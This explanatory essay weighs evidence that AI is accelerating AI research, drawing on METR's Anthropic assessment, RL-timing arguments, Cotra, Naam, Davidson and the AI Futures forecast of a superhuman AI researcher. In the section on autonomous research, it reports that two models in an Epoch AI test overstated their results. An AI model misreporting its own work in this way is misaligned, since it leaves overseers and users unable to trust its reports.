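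The paper estimates that acceleration would become self-sustaining if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) raised research productivity by at least 15%. Reports from engineers suggest that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents launched, and that it is rising. At 9%, a ten-point increase would multiply productivity by 2.4, short of the 4.0 needed. In a 2026 note for METR, two of the paper's authors, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, call this calibration "very loose". They found no overwhelming evidence for any particular bottleneck and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration. A year earlier, Whitfill had assumed that such an acceleration would not happen, partly to simplify the model.

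### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best-informed estimate of how much AI already speeds up research comes from METR. Its staff worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, where they studied internal data and held about 15 interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true pace were only 1.3 times the earlier rate, or three times that rate.

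Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably helped start it in late 2025.

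METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. This is evidence that progress can speed up without faster growth in spending, which the 2025 model did not allow. It doesn't show that progress would continue if spending stopped growing, because Anthropic's compute bill was still rising almost fourfold a year, and most of it went to research and other uses besides serving customers.

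Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR says much of the key evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*, METR could not publish Anthropic's estimate of its progress on fundamental algorithms, as distinct from better training methods. METR reported no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. That analysis would be the most useful part for judging what would happen if spending stopped growing.

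### A late effect of reinforcement learning

The doubling in the pace of progress that METR reports could instead come from large-scale RL taking effect late at Anthropic, as nostalgebraist suspects, and giving it a boost like the one OpenAI got in 2024. If AI research assistants had doubled the pace again, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as before 2024, but each company has sped up only once, by about the same factor.

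One of METR's own results fits this reading. When METR included models from every developer, the acceleration shrank from 1.9 to 1.4 times, as we would expect if OpenAI had already sped up during METR's baseline period. METR's other possible explanations are that Anthropic's early scores may be too low or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

The shape of Anthropic's curve is also disputable. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump with Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replotted the scores and found that a jump combined with a milder acceleration, to 1.63 times the earlier slope, fits quite well. RL could have caused the jump, and AI assistance could have caused some of the growth since. METR's account is consistent with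 this, because its figure of 80% applies only to the current acceleration.

### What AI can do without researchers

AI models have done badly in direct tests of independent research. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* described a test in which models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

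In July, AI agents did all the engineering in an experiment that Kapoor and Narayanan summarized, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), but they too failed to satisfy the original researchers. Newsroom America reports a consistent result from METR's November tests of judgment, in which models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results fit nostalgebraist's reading better than METR's, but they do not refute METR's. The tests measured what AI can do alone, whereas Anthropic's researchers choose the questions and let AI do much of the rest. METR itself found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. A team could plausibly work much faster with such a system even if it produced little of value alone. The tests also used released models, and Anthropic had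 stronger ones.

OpenAI's internal data is harder to reconcile with a doubling. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, points out that researchers' use of coding tools and tokens rose by about 900% after July, while the number of experiments per researcher almost leveled off. If AI assistance had doubled progress at Anthropic, OpenAI should show some sign of a similar effect, since its models are nearly as good. We would also expect the number of experiments to level off if experiment compute were the bottleneck, as Whitfill and colleagues assumed. But researchers may have been running larger experiments or choosing them better, which a count of experiments would not show.

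### How strong the feedback is

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) that the feedback from AI helping to improve AI is too weak to sustain itself. He estimates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger, because each advance takes more resources than the last. As of September 2026, he saw no sign of runaway acceleration in the data, though he still expected very rapid progress.

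In November, Naam added evidence from real work at OpenAI and Google. By his figures, AI could complete tasks with 80% success only if they took a person no more than about 12 minutes at OpenAI or 9 minutes at Google, while an extrapolation of METR's chart gave 26.7 hours. At OpenAI, this time limit also grew much more slowly between June and October than such extrapolations predict. If AI is that unreliable at everyday research, it seems unlikely to replace many researchers.

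METR's report, published five weeks after Naam's first essay, is the main evidence on the other side. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that a doubled pace of progress implies a far larger boost to research labor. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report or see its redacted parts. She reasons that training compute is growing no faster than before, so methods must be improving about two to three times as fast. If experiment compute and labor matter equally, and only labor has received a boost, that boost must be the square of the speedup, or four to nine times. Because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, she argues that the boost today must be larger still, perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelvefold.

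Even a tenfold boost may not be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. On the trend that dprkay uses, Anthropic's capability score has been rising by about 29 points a year. If the boost built up evenly over a year, each point raised researchers' productivity by 8%, close to the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues estimated but well short of their 15% threshold. If it all came within the last six months, each point raised productivity by about 17%, which meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. This comparison is rough because the two indices may not have the same scale, but it shows that the timing of the boost matters as much as its size. Anthropic has not published enough to settle the question.

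Cotra's figures also suggest that Anthropic could keep its training runs at their present size and still progress at the old rate. Suppose methods used to triple efficiency every year and now improve 2.5 times as fast. They would then multiply efficiency by about 16 a year, slightly more than the old combined gain from spending, chips and methods. But Anthropic would have to keep increasing its compute for experiments, or find an ever larger boost to labor to make up for not doing so.

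### Gains that would shrink without larger runs

Some methods save more in larger training runs, so their benefits would stop growing if the runs did. Tom Davidson of Forethought considers how much this weakens the case for an acceleration driven by software alone. The case depends on a ratio:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If r is above 1 and AI does all the research, each gain in efficiency makes possible more than enough research to repeat it. But estimates of r come from years when training runs were growing, so they include gains that a developer with constant compute would not get.

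Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the size of the error with invented numbers. A company uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ for the same performance, so it reports a 3.3-fold gain. But at the 2025 scale of 10²⁵ operations, the new methods reduce the operations needed by a factor of only 2.5. Davidson expects the error to be small because he thinks companies measure their progress every few months, and compute grows little in that time.

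A small error can still matter if r is close to 1. In Davidson's example, measuring once a year would turn a true value of 0.91 into an estimate of 1.2, wrongly placing r above the threshold of 1. With measurements every three months, an estimate of 1.2 would correspond to a true value of about 1.1, which is still above the threshold. Davidson wants companies to publish the figures needed to make the correction.

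His argument is about how to measure methods researchers have already found, not how hard it would be to find new ones without larger tests. Algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute, which Cunningham and colleagues count as evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration.

### The AI Futures forecast

METR's report had its largest effect on the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. By "superhuman" they mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather lose its human researchers than its automated ones. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo,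 who had the shortest timelines in the group, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

They interpret METR's findings as a 1.7-fold speedup caused by AI, which matches 80% of the measured increase of 0.9. Their most aggressive forecast in August had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive:

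| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Their own model, limited to runs that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speedup per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the productivity boost that staff report | Mid-2028 |

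Several of these methods draw on information about the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. If nostalgebraist is right, the speedup caused by AI is smaller than 1.7-fold and the first estimate loses its basis. The second estimate does not depend on AI speeding up research any further, but it assumes that the recent pace will last, and it might not if that pace reflects a one-time boost from RL. Lifland and colleagues say that they published quickly and may have made modeling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion.

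The forecast rules out a deliberate slowdown, but it does not cover the case where investors stop increasing their funding. In that case, a superhuman researcher could choose better experiments and waste fewer of them, but would have little more compute to run them on than human researchers have today. If experiments are as important as Whitfill and colleagues assume, progress could slow soon after the easiest efficiency gains ran out.
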